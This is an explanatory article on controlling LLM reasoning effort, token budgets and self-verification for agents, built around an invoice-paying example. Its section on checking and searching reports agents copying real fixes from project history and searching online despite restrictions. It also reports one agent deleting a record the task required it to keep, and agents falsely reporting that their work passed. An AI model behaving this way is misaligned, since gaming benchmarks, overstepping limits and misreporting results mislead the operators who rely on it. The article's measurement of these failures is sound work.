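On maths, the resulting model, e1, used about a third as many tokens as the model it started from, with equal or better accuracy. At full effort, it used only about 20% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems. The setting also changed the length of its answers to science, law-school admission and general-knowledge questions, although the training contained only maths. But its accuracy on the science and general-knowledge questions fell below the original model's, so learning to reason more briefly on one kind of work may reduce accuracy on another.

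An operator with a token budget can't tell from a percentage how many tokens a job will take. Kleinman and colleagues partly solve this after training by running 45 sample problems at different settings and using the results to rescale the percentages, so that "50%" means about half the tokens the model would use at full effort. The invoice company would have to do the same on its own invoices, and then convert the percentages into tokens.

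### Interrupting or steering the reasoning

An operator can also limit how long a model reasons when the model hasn't been trained to control this itself. With Qwen3 models, the software can stop the reasoning when it reaches the limit and insert a sentence telling the model to answer from what it has so far. This enforces the limit but may interrupt the model halfway through a calculation.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, leave the main model unchanged and train a small second model to estimate how much reasoning remains. At the start of each paragraph, the small model estimates, for every token the main model might write next, the probability that the reasoning would then finish within the budget. The software multiplies the main model's probability for each token by this estimate and rescales the results to add up to one.

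Suppose the main model gives "Wait" a probability of 70% and "So" a probability of 30%. If the reasoning has a 20% chance of finishing in time after "Wait" and a 90% chance after "So", multiplying each word's probability by its chance of finishing gives 0.14 and 0.27. After rescaling, "So" has a probability of 66%, and the model is more likely to move towards a conclusion. Early in a large budget, the two chances of finishing would be nearly equal, so the method would change the probabilities little.

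Li and colleagues compared their method, guidance, with interruption on Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, the model answered 96.2% correctly with its full reasoning, which averaged 4,613 tokens. With interruption, it averaged 2,545 tokens and scored 90.2%. With guidance, it averaged 2,062 tokens and scored 93.0%. On the much harder AIME 2024 exam, both methods cut the reasoning from 13,660 tokens to about 4,000, and the score fell from 73.3% to 43.3% with interruption and 50.0% with guidance. That exam has only thirty problems, so the methods differed by two answers. With both methods, the model answered many fewer problems correctly when the limit was that far below the number of tokens it would normally use.

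### How closely trained models keep to a length

On maths problems, L1's average output was within about 3% of the requested length. Verma's Qwen3-8B, which wasn't trained to follow a length request, was on average 69% too long when asked for 256 tokens and 28% too short when asked for 1,024. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but the gap is large.

Misses in opposite directions also cancel out in an average. The typical miss on a single maths problem, measured as a root-mean-square error, was 18% of the requested length. Outside maths, L1's average error rose to 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model for another 500 steps, which reduced these errors to 11% and 24% but slightly lowered accuracy at the longest lengths. They suggest that a model that keeps strictly to the requested length has less room to continue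 when a problem proves difficult.

In tests on MATH-500, Wen and colleagues' BudgetThinker model finished within its limit on 79.8% of problems when the limit was 2,000 tokens, 95.4% when it was 4,000 and 97.2% when it was 10,000. Much of its success at 2,000 tokens came from training with tighter limits. After reinforcement learning with only a 6,000-token limit, the model had finished within 2,000 tokens on 47% of problems.

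A high compliance rate at a generous token limit is weak evidence that a model can control its effort. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B stayed within 1,024 tokens on 84% of problems without being trained to do so, because it seldom needed more. When the limit was 256 tokens, low enough to matter, it complied on only about 18%. An operator who wants to know whether a model follows a limit should therefore look at results for limits below the number of tokens the model would otherwise use.

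L1 and the BudgetThinker model in these tests have only 1.5 billion parameters and were trained almost entirely on maths. An agent that reads invoices and searches a database does quite different work, so expecting errors of 3% from it would be unwise.

### Advisory and enforced controls in products

Commercial products combine settings that influence the model with limits that software enforces.

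| Control | What it covers | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Length requested in the prompt | Reasoning | Advisory |
| Effort level or number | How much the model reasons, and for Claude all its output | Advisory |
| Anthropic's task budget | A whole job, including tool results | Advisory |
| Maximum output tokens | One request to the model | Enforced |
| Interruption of reasoning | One stretch of reasoning | Enforced |
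| Token count kept by the harness | A whole job | Enforced |

Anthropic's current models have five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Most of the models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium, so an operator who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without choosing a level drops from high to medium. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as it does on Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5.

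No effort level guarantees that the model will think before a particular step. In a job with many tool calls, the model tends to do most of its reasoning right after the user's message, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns that it may do none at later steps, even at max. The invoice agent might think carefully about the invoice but not think at all about the database result. Prompt wording is even less reliable. In Anthropic's tests, asking Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort and above.

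Inkling's number is advisory too. According to Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, a higher value generally encourages more reasoning but doesn't guarantee a longer response, and the model may still reason at a value of 0. OpenAI and Google also offer named levels, and both let developers cap the number of output tokens. Thinking Machines' benchmark tables from mid-2026 list GPT-5.6 Sol at "max" or "xhigh" and Gemini 3.1 Pro at "high".

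A task budget is closer to what the invoice company needs, because it covers the whole job. The developer sets a total, and Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown into the conversation, much as BudgetThinker inserts its markers. The count includes reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the final text. The harness resends the history at each step, but the countdown doesn't count any of it twice. In an example from Anthropic's *Task budgets*, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens uses 19,000 of them to check code for security flaws over three requests. The feature is still in beta, and its minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, the same as the invoice agent's limit.

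The countdown helps Claude finish in an orderly way, but Claude may still exceed the total, for instance when stopping halfway through an action would do more harm than completing it. The enforced limit is the maximum number of output tokens, which applies to each request separately. If the company sets it at 8,000 and an invoice takes six requests, the agent could write 48,000 tokens without exceeding it. To enforce a limit of 20,000 for the whole invoice, the harness has to add up the tokens after each request, lower the next request's maximum to what remains, and stop when nothing is left.

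Lower effort can also lead a model to skip checks that the budget requires. Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. The company paying the bills might well choose low effort for routine ones, since it is the cheapest setting. The harness should then run the search for past payments itself and block payment until it has a result.

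## Choosing how much effort a task needs

An operator usually has to pick an effort level before knowing how hard the work will be, and the result doesn't show whether the choice was right. If the invoice agent handles a bill correctly at the highest level, the company can't tell whether the lowest level would have worked too, at a fraction of the price. Economists call such a purchase a credence good. Car repairs are another example, because few drivers can tell, even afterwards, how much of the work the car needed.

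*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on the same tasks at different effort levels. The models are three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, and the open models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 (30 competition maths problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), require a single answer to each question. The other two, Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (44 of its repairs to real software), test agents.

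### Tasks gained and tasks lost

Models usually solved more tasks with more effort. On AIME, seven of the eight models did best, or tied for best, at the highest effort level tested. The results for agents were less regular. The table shows the percentage of Terminal-Bench tasks that each of four models solved. The last column is "xhigh" for the GPT-5.6 models and "max" for the others, and a dash marks a level the model doesn't offer.

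| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 |

With 89 tasks, each figure is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so only the larger differences mean much.

A model can also solve more tasks overall at a higher effort level while failing some it solved at a lower one. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on the science questions, it gained 21 and lost five, for a net gain of 16. It failed all four attempts at each of the five it lost. At xhigh, Sol solved five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. Each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest.

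Chance, rather than the extra thinking, could explain why some tasks were solved at low effort but failed at high effort. Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task only once per effort level, and a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next at the same setting. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks at every effort level. With one run per level, we would expect it to solve about 16 tasks at low effort that it fails at high effort, and about 16 at high effort that it fails at low effort.

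Sun and colleagues looked for tasks that models lost when effort increased, using published results from DeepSWE, a software benchmark with 113 tasks and four runs per level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Every model still lost at least one task at each step up, and Sonnet 5 gained seven and lost twelve between high and xhigh. The losses occurred at rates comparable to chance, so the researchers call them "observed reversals" and don't claim that more effort lowered the odds of solving any task. Still, one run at the highest level isn't guaranteed to solve a task that low effort can solve.

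### Paying more for the same result

The evidence on cost is firmer. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model had solved at every effort level, where extra effort can't have added a success. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. The increases on Terminal-Bench were more typical, with going from low to xhigh effort multiplying the cost by 2.5 for Sol and 3.0 for Sonnet 5.

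The increase comes partly from longer reasoning within each call to the model and partly from extra calls. On the software repairs that Sol always solved, its average number of calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh, and the cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Because the harness resends the whole history with each call, the charge for text the model reads rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

Sun and colleagues conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier than a ceiling that the model reaches only when it needs to. This isn't true of every model. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) found that OpenAI's two gpt-oss models reasoned at about the same length on simple arithmetic at low, medium and high effort. Running easy tasks at high effort may therefore cost little extra with gpt-oss but several times as much with Sol.

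Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. On tasks that Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off. Turning reasoning off removed the cost of reasoning, but the extra calls raised the input cost from about 0.2 cents to 2.6 cents, and the total was 4.6 times as high.

### More checking and more searching

Extra effort also changes what an agent does. SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent a copy of a software project, and the project's history can contain the real developers' fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. Sun and colleagues then built a version that removed the history and restricted internet access. Sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh.

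In the original version, Sol's success rate rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at xhigh. In the corrected version, where Sol could no longer copy, it was 59.1% at both settings, so the apparent gain from effort disappeared on this small set of tasks. Some gains remained in the corrected version, such as Kimi K3's rise from 54.5% to 70.5%. An operator should find out whether a benchmark gain depends on copying. An invoice agent may save time by looking up how the company handled a similar bill, but if it copies a mistaken approval, it repeats the mistake.

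The agents also checked their work more at higher effort, whether or not the checking helped. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5's average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 at its lowest effort level to 12.3 at its highest on tasks it solved at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. On one task, Sol at its highest level reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's test for that limit. Sol's low-effort run passed. When GLM-5.2 was told to remove secrets from a code repository, it checked more at max effort but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep.

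### Fixed level, model's choice or retry

An operator can let the model choose the effort level for each task. Sun and colleagues showed each model the task description and a list of levels, and told it to pick the lowest level at which it would still succeed. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. On the original software repairs, Kimi K3 succeeded 79.5% of the time, the same as with random choice, and cost only 3% less. This is probably because a task description seldom shows where the difficulty lies.

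A router with access to the work in progress has more information for choosing the effort level. *Ares* (2026) trains a small separate model to read the agent's history before each step, write a brief rationale and set the effort for that step only.

The simplest alternative is to start at the lowest level and, if the attempt fails an external check, start over at the highest. Sun and colleagues call this naïve laddering. Compared with always using the highest level, it cut the median cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected software repairs. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the success rate for all eight models, for example from 83.0% to 88.6% for Sol, from 76.1% to 83.0% for Sonnet 5 and from 73.0% to 84.3% for Kimi K3. Its effect on cost there varied widely.

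| Model | Change in bill | Change including waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

The last column values a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and assumes the user sits idle while the model writes. That assumption may suit a programmer waiting for a fix, but nobody waits for an overnight batch of invoices, so the invoice company should look at the bill instead of this column.

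The policy's success figures are somewhat too favorable. Sun and colleagues calculated them from their saved runs instead of running the policy live, and they assumed a check that is always right. The policy therefore gets credit for every task solved at either level and can't do worse than the highest level alone. It also gets two attempts where a fixed level gets one. Using the DeepSWE results, they compared it with other ways of using two attempts. Sol solved 59.6% of tasks with two tries at low effort for $1.69 a task, 76.8% with low and then xhigh for $3.80, and 79.9% with two tries at xhigh for $6.04. Two tries at xhigh may be the best choice if the consequences of failure are serious enough.

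### When a retry saves money

Suppose a low-effort attempt costs 1 and solves 70% of tasks, and a high-effort attempt costs 4. Every task gets the cheap attempt, and 30% also need the expensive one, so the average cost is

1 + 0.30 × 4 = 2.2,

compared with 4 for using high effort every time. The saving shrinks as low effort fails more often.

| Share solved at low effort | Average cost with retry | Cost of always using high effort |
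|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 | 4 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 4 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 4 |

Starting with a low-effort attempt breaks even when its chance of success equals the work it takes divided by the work a high-effort attempt takes, here 25%. Below that, the low-effort attempt usually fails and the agent has to make the high-effort one anyway.

The formula uses the same high-effort cost for every task, but the tasks that low effort fails probably cost more. Suppose a high-effort attempt costs 2 on the 70% of tasks that low effort can solve and about 8.7 on the rest, so the average is still 4. The retry policy then costs 1 + 0.30 × 8.7, or about 3.6, so it saves about 10% instead of 45%.

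Something like this may explain why DeepSeek V4 Flash's bill rose by 88%. It solved 56% of Terminal-Bench tasks at low effort, which would normally make retrying cheaper. Either its low-effort runs must have cost nearly as much as its high-effort ones, if not more, or the tasks it retried must have been unusually expensive.

### When failures go unnoticed

The policy also needs a check that can detect failure. Benchmarks have tests for this, and so does much software. Without one, the agent never retries. In the example above, it would spend 1 per task and leave 30 wrong results in every 100. A check with a false-pass rate of 50% would catch half of them, at an average cost of 1.6 per task. The cost falls as the check misses more failures, so a company that tracks only its spending might think the policy was improving.

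An agent's own verdict on its work is often unreliable. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) had agents spend simulated workdays in office jobs, then asked five models whether each day had gone well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the days that had failed the benchmark's checks. More effort may not make the verdict more accurate. In the data-analysis tasks of *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), agents often overestimated their own results, and this didn't improve as effort rose.

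For invoices, the clearest sign of failure is a supplier's complaint, which arrives after the company has lost its $94. A retry has to happen before the payment, so its trigger must be something the agent or harness can detect by then, such as a total that doesn't match the order or a confidence below the threshold.

Running out of tokens is another useful sign that a task needs more effort, and the harness can always detect it. In the maths tests in *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), 45.4% of first attempts on MATH-500 hit their token limit before giving an answer, compared with 2.9% on the easier GSM8K. A second pass or a larger first budget often led to a correct answer on those MATH-500 problems. Second passes over finished answers were riskier, because the model sometimes invented an error and replaced a correct answer. There was also more to gain from setting a better first budget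 than from choosing better which answers to revisit.

### Where extra effort stops paying

Extra reasoning usually brings diminishing returns. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of seven models at fixed lengths, made them answer multiple-choice questions from the reasoning they had done so far, and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

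| Token limit | Accuracy | Cost as a share of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 65.5% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 73.1% | 43% |
| 8,000 | 76.2% | 74% |
| 32,000 | 77.2% | 96% |
| None | 76.9% | 100% |

Increasing the number of tokens from 500 to 2,000 gained 7.6 points for about a fifth of the full cost. Increasing it from 8,000 to 32,000 added about the same cost but gained one point.

Performance on individual tasks may not rise smoothly with effort. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests the scientific judgment of agents that run experiments. On one group of its tasks, Anthropic's Opus improved its error score 2.9-fold when raised from the default effort level to high. At xhigh the improvement was 28-fold, and its median output grew from 5,100 tokens to 47,000. An operator who tried only high would have missed most of the gain. In a particle-physics analysis from *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), the largest gain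 came between low and medium effort. Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 11% of the expert score at low, and averaged 36% at medium, 49% at high and 38% at max. A session at max cost $69, twice as much as one at medium. The top three levels can't be ranked, because each level had only three sessions and scores at medium ranged from 8% to 89%.

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found that reasoning helps most when each step depends on the one before, as in a maths competition, and least when the model mainly has to recall facts. When its reasoning effort was raised from high to max, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 2.4 points on one very hard exam and lost 1.7 on GPQA Diamond.

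The most worrying result for an agent that pays bills comes from Barres and colleagues, who found that across nine models, higher effort cut failures to do something required by 30% but cut forbidden actions, such as promising a customer what only a manager may offer, by only 10%. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in negotiations, where Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to a pushy teammate in 90% of runs at its default effort level and 96% at high effort. Raising the effort may help the invoice agent finish more bills without making it much better at leaving the wrong ones unpaid, which is another reason to have the harness enforce approvals.

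Models also differ in how much they gain from more effort. In CoworkerBench, Opus 5.5 completed 20% of tasks at low effort and 47% at max, while its cost rose from $0.33 to $2.55 a run. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 rose from 55% to 68%. The other seven models gained between 1.7 and 8.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance, although the cost of one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, rose from $1.05 to $7.54 a run. Changing the model can improve results more than changing the effort level. At low effort, Astra 6.2 wrote an average of six reasoning tokens a run and did as well as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did with 41,000.

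On narrow tasks such as grading proofs, more reasoning effort can improve one model's accuracy without improving another's. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had models grade proofs as pass or fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human graders 84% of the time at both default and high effort, but the cost of grading 200 proofs rose from $7 to $29. Agreement for gpt-oss-120b rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest.

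### What to measure before fixing a level

An effort level's name and another model's results predict little, so an operator has to test the levels on its own work. Wani and colleagues suggest starting at medium or high on a representative sample and going up a level only if the gain justifies the cost. Given the late jump in *SciResearch-Eval*, it seems wise to try the highest level at least once too.

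The test should use the exact request that the agent will send. Moon (2026) found in *The Price of Thinking* that requests that don't specify effort run at medium on GPT-5.6 models and high on Claude Fable 5. Claude Sonnet 5's documented default is also high, but in Moon's test, requests that asked for high effort cost 15% more than requests that omitted the setting, with no detectable difference in accuracy. With high effort requested, the median call cost four cents and the most expensive cost 59 cents, so an average is a poor basis for a spending limit.

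A useful way to compare effort levels is to divide the total resources used, including those used on failures, by the number of correct results. A level that uses less per attempt can use more per correct result. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. The invoice company also has to count wrong payments separately from unpaid bills, because wrong payments do it far more harm.

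An extra 10,000 tokens per invoice costs the company five cents at $5 per million, and a correct payment is worth $100 more than a wrong one, so the extra effort pays for itself if it corrects one payment in 2,000. The company would need a very large sample to measure such a small change in the error rate directly.

Running two effort levels on the same past invoices, without making any payments, is more efficient. If they reach the same decision on 988 out of 1,000 invoices, a clerk needs to check only the other 12. Say the higher level was right on nine of these and the lower level on three. If the levels were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in seven, so the company should repeat the test on another batch. Until then, it can reasonably use the higher level, since the extra tokens for 1,000 invoices cost $50 and a single wrong payment costs $94.

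## Checking work before acting on it

The invoice agent may pay without asking the clerk only when its confidence is above 0.96. When its confidence is lower, passing a check can sometimes raise it enough to avoid the $4 cost of asking. How much the agent's confidence should rise after a passed check depends on which errors the check can detect and how often it misses them.

### Five kinds of check

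| Check | Example | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a test | Recalculate the total with a program | Slips in sums, broken rules | Anything the test doesn't cover |
| Compare with a source | Search the list of past payments | False beliefs about the records | Mistakes in the records, facts nobody wrote down |
| Repeat the task | Read the invoice five times and compare | Misreadings that come and go | Mistakes the agent makes every time |
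| Reread the work | Go back over the reasoning before paying | Skipped lines, contradictions | Assumptions the agent still holds |
| Use a second model | Have another company's model review the payment | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors both models make |

If the agent always takes 03/04 to mean 4 March, it will get the same wrong date each time it reads an invoice dated 3 April, even if it reads it five times. A second model may read the date correctly, or it may have learned the same habit from similar text. Rereading the invoice also can't reveal the consultant's discount, because nobody wrote it down.

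*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a deterministic check, such as a test suite, wherever one exists. Such a check applies a fixed rule, so persuasive reasoning can't change the result. The guide reserves model judgment for work that has no such check, and says a model should never judge its own work.

The operator should decide which check covers which requirement, because models are poor at this. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) used 73 rules from a working credit agent and found that models tended to overstate what a check could settle and made the same mistakes on the difficult rules. Only 24 of the rules needed judgment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

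### What a pass is worth

Suppose a check passes 98% of correct payments and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 invoices that each have a 0.90 chance of being right.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Passed | 882 | 20 | 97.8% |
| Failed | 18 | 80 | 18.4% |

When an invoice passes the check, the agent's confidence rises to about 0.978, which is high enough for the agent to pay it. Paying the 902 invoices that passed is worth $3,412, and asking the clerk about the other 98 is worth $196. The total is $3,608, compared with $2,000 for asking about all 1,000 without running the check. The check is therefore worth about $1.61 an invoice, before the cost of running it.

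If the check instead passes 80% of wrong payments, a pass covers 882 correct invoices and 80 wrong ones, and confidence rises only to 0.917. The agent then has to ask the clerk whether or not the invoice passes, so running the check gains nothing. For invoices at 0.90, this happens whenever the check passes more than about 37% of wrong payments.

False passes reduce the check's value more than false alarms do here. If the check passed 90% of correct payments instead of 98%, its value would fall by 29 cents. Raising the false-pass rate by the same eight points, from 20% to 28%, would reduce the value by 77 cents.

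### How well agents check their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured these rates for ten models on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. For each run, they recreated the agent's first complete solution, ran the benchmark's official test on it and compared the result with what the agent's own checks had shown. They counted only checks that gathered evidence, such as running the program or inspecting a file, and not statements that the work looked right.

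The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs, although they weren't told to. On average, the checks passed 90% of correct solutions but caught only 61% of wrong ones. Because 32% of first solutions were correct, only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. A failure was much more informative, since 93% of the solutions that failed were wrong.

Stronger models did not check their work more strictly. GPT-5.5 caught 50% of its wrong solutions, while the small Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%. Still, 64% of the solutions GPT-5.5 passed were correct, compared with 30% for Qwen3.5-9B, because more of GPT-5.5's first solutions were correct. A stronger model's errors may be harder to find.

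The average rates come from tasks other than checking invoices, but they show how high the threshold is. If a check passes 90% of correct payments and 39% of wrong ones, a pass would raise the probability that an invoice is correct from 0.90 to about 0.955. That is still below the threshold, so the agent would have to ask.

Reusable checking programs written by agents can be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 36 configurations, and in all of them the programs were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work. Most false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. A program like that would send every invoice to the clerk, so the company should try any new check on known good and known bad invoices before using it.

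### Finding an error and fixing it

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) recounts reports from 2023 that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when correcting them without outside feedback. Models then mostly answered without the long reasoning that is now common, and few could run a program to test their answers.

Agents now improve their work a good deal after the first complete version. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy rose from 32% to 57%. This doesn't contradict the 2023 finding, because the agents had outside feedback from the command line. But they repaired only 49% of the errors they detected. GPT-5.5 repaired 75%, and Qwen3.5-9B repaired 24%. Small models still have trouble without feedback. According to *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), their accuracy tends to fall as their self-correction gets longer, even in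 models trained to reason.

Training can improve checking. Luo and colleagues had a Qwen model produce a solution, then had a stronger model, GLM-5.2, check and repair it. They trained the Qwen model to imitate only the checking and repair. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 46% to 63%, compared with 55% when it imitated GLM-5.2's work from start to finish. The method probably worked better because the model practised on the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

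Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, gives a rule for when replacing a suspect answer pays. Let e be the share of suspect answers that are wrong, r the share of those that a replacement fixes, and h the share of correct ones that it spoils. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a replacement costs c, replacing pays when

er − (1 − e)h > c.

A signal can detect errors very well and still fail this test. In one of Sethi's experiments, a small model carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. A checker reworded each prompt three ways and replaced the model's action if fewer than half the answers matched it. The agreement score was higher for a successful run than for a failed one 99% of the time. Yet the model succeeded on the same 11 of 30 tasks with or without the checker, and in a longer version the checker used 4.3 times as many calls to the model without changing any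 result.

In the invoice example, 80 of the 98 failed invoices are wrong, so e is 0.82. If redoing the work fixes half of those and spoils a tenth of the correct ones, the left side is 0.39, well above the cost of the extra tokens. But only about 56 of the 98 would then be right. Even if a redone invoice passed the check, the agent's confidence would be only about 0.87, so it would still have to ask the clerk. Sethi's rule suits a system that will use its answer whether or not it redoes the work. An agent that can ask for help should redo the work only if that could raise its confidence above the threshold.

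### A second check and its blind spots

Suppose invoices that pass one check go through a second with the same pass rates and independent errors. Of the 882 correct invoices that passed the first check, about 864 pass again, but only 4 of the 20 wrong ones do, so confidence rises from 0.978 to 0.995. If the second check shares all the first one's blind spots and always gives the same result, confidence stays at 0.978. If 12 of the 20 wrong invoices pass again instead of 4, confidence rises to 0.986.

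Models' errors overlap heavily. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, points out that no method of voting or choosing among answers can succeed on a task that every model gets wrong. On open-ended maths and code, estimates based on pairs of models understated the share of such tasks by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

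Repeating the task with one model has the same weakness. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate computing course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models science and maths questions, repeating each question 50 times and producing 265,000 answers. In 77% of cases on the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. The shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

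GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller test of newer Claude models had similar results. When at least 80% of a model's answers to a question agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time. Sonnet and GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, about twice as many as chance would predict. The answer keys for a few questions may have been wrong, which would make the models look less accurate than they were.

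Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right, since it rose with accuracy for every model and question set in the main study. An agent can also use it to decide when to stop sampling. Ding calculated that stopping once the answers agreed would have used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate. The invoice agent could stop rereading a blurred total when three readings match, but it should not count the match as three independent checks.

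### What repeated scoring cannot remove

A model can also score its own work several times and average the scores. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, studied how far this helps. They took pairs of solutions, one correct and one wrong, and measured the probability p that the model scored the wrong one at least as high. They divided this error into two parts:

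p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the squared bias, which measures consistent mistakes, and the second is the variance, which measures inconsistency. If the model prefers the wrong solution half the time, each part is 0.25. If it always prefers the wrong one, the variance is zero and the whole error is squared bias. Averaging more scores makes the model more consistent, which helps only if it tends to prefer the correct solution.

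Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B, each produced 128 solutions to every problem in sets of maths, coding and puzzle tasks, then scored them. Doubling the rounds of scoring from 10 to 20 reduced the variance by 19% to 28%, but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had the same difficulty when it made eight attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and chose the one it judged best. Its success rate levelled off about nine percentage points below the share of tasks on which at least one attempt was correct.

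Changing what the model looked at helped more than repeating the check. One maths problem asked for the smallest value of a product of three positive numbers, and a wrong solution assumed that all three were greater than 1. The model gave this solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials when scoring it alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 when scoring it in random groups of four solutions. In one of these groups, the model found the bad assumption after comparing the solution with another that had a smaller answer.

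Using a different model as the judge also helped. When gpt-oss-20b scored Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, the share of correct choices rose from 68% to 75% on maths and from 57% to 72% on code. Gpt-oss-20b is also more capable, so this doesn't show that using a different model is enough. Gemma-4-E4B had about as much bias as Qwen on the coding problems, but the two disagreed on 14% of pairs, so some of their mistakes were different.

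### Checking one requirement at a time

A single score for a whole answer can hide one failed requirement among many that are met. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents answer hard research questions by searching documents or the web. Their method splits each question into requirements. The model looks for evidence on each requirement and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found. The method picks the answer with the largest share of supported requirements, and stops searching early if an answer meets them all.

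This method raised GPT-5-mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 59.2% to 67.4%, using up to four searches per question. Taking the most common answer raised it only to 60.1%, because correct answers were often in the minority. The method's advantage over others was sometimes small. Gemini 3 Flash reached 76.9% with it, compared with 76.8% when the model wrote a final answer after reading all four candidates.

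The marks were mostly reliable, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 256 of 266. But wrong answers still met many of the requirements. In a small sample of Gemini's wrong answers, 81% of the marks were "supported". An invoice can have the right supplier, order and amount but the wrong bank account, so the agent should pay only if every requirement passes, even if the average is high.

An agent should not treat missing evidence as support for a claim. When Zhao and colleagues counted "not found" as "supported", GPT-5-mini's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, which removed nearly all the gain from checking.

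### Dividing compute between attempts and checks

If an agent can make several attempts and use one that passes a check, it has to divide its tokens between the two. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives a formula for the result. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the check passes correct work at rate t and wrong work at rate f. An attempt then passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the agent makes N attempts and picks at random among those that pass, its chance of success is

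(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

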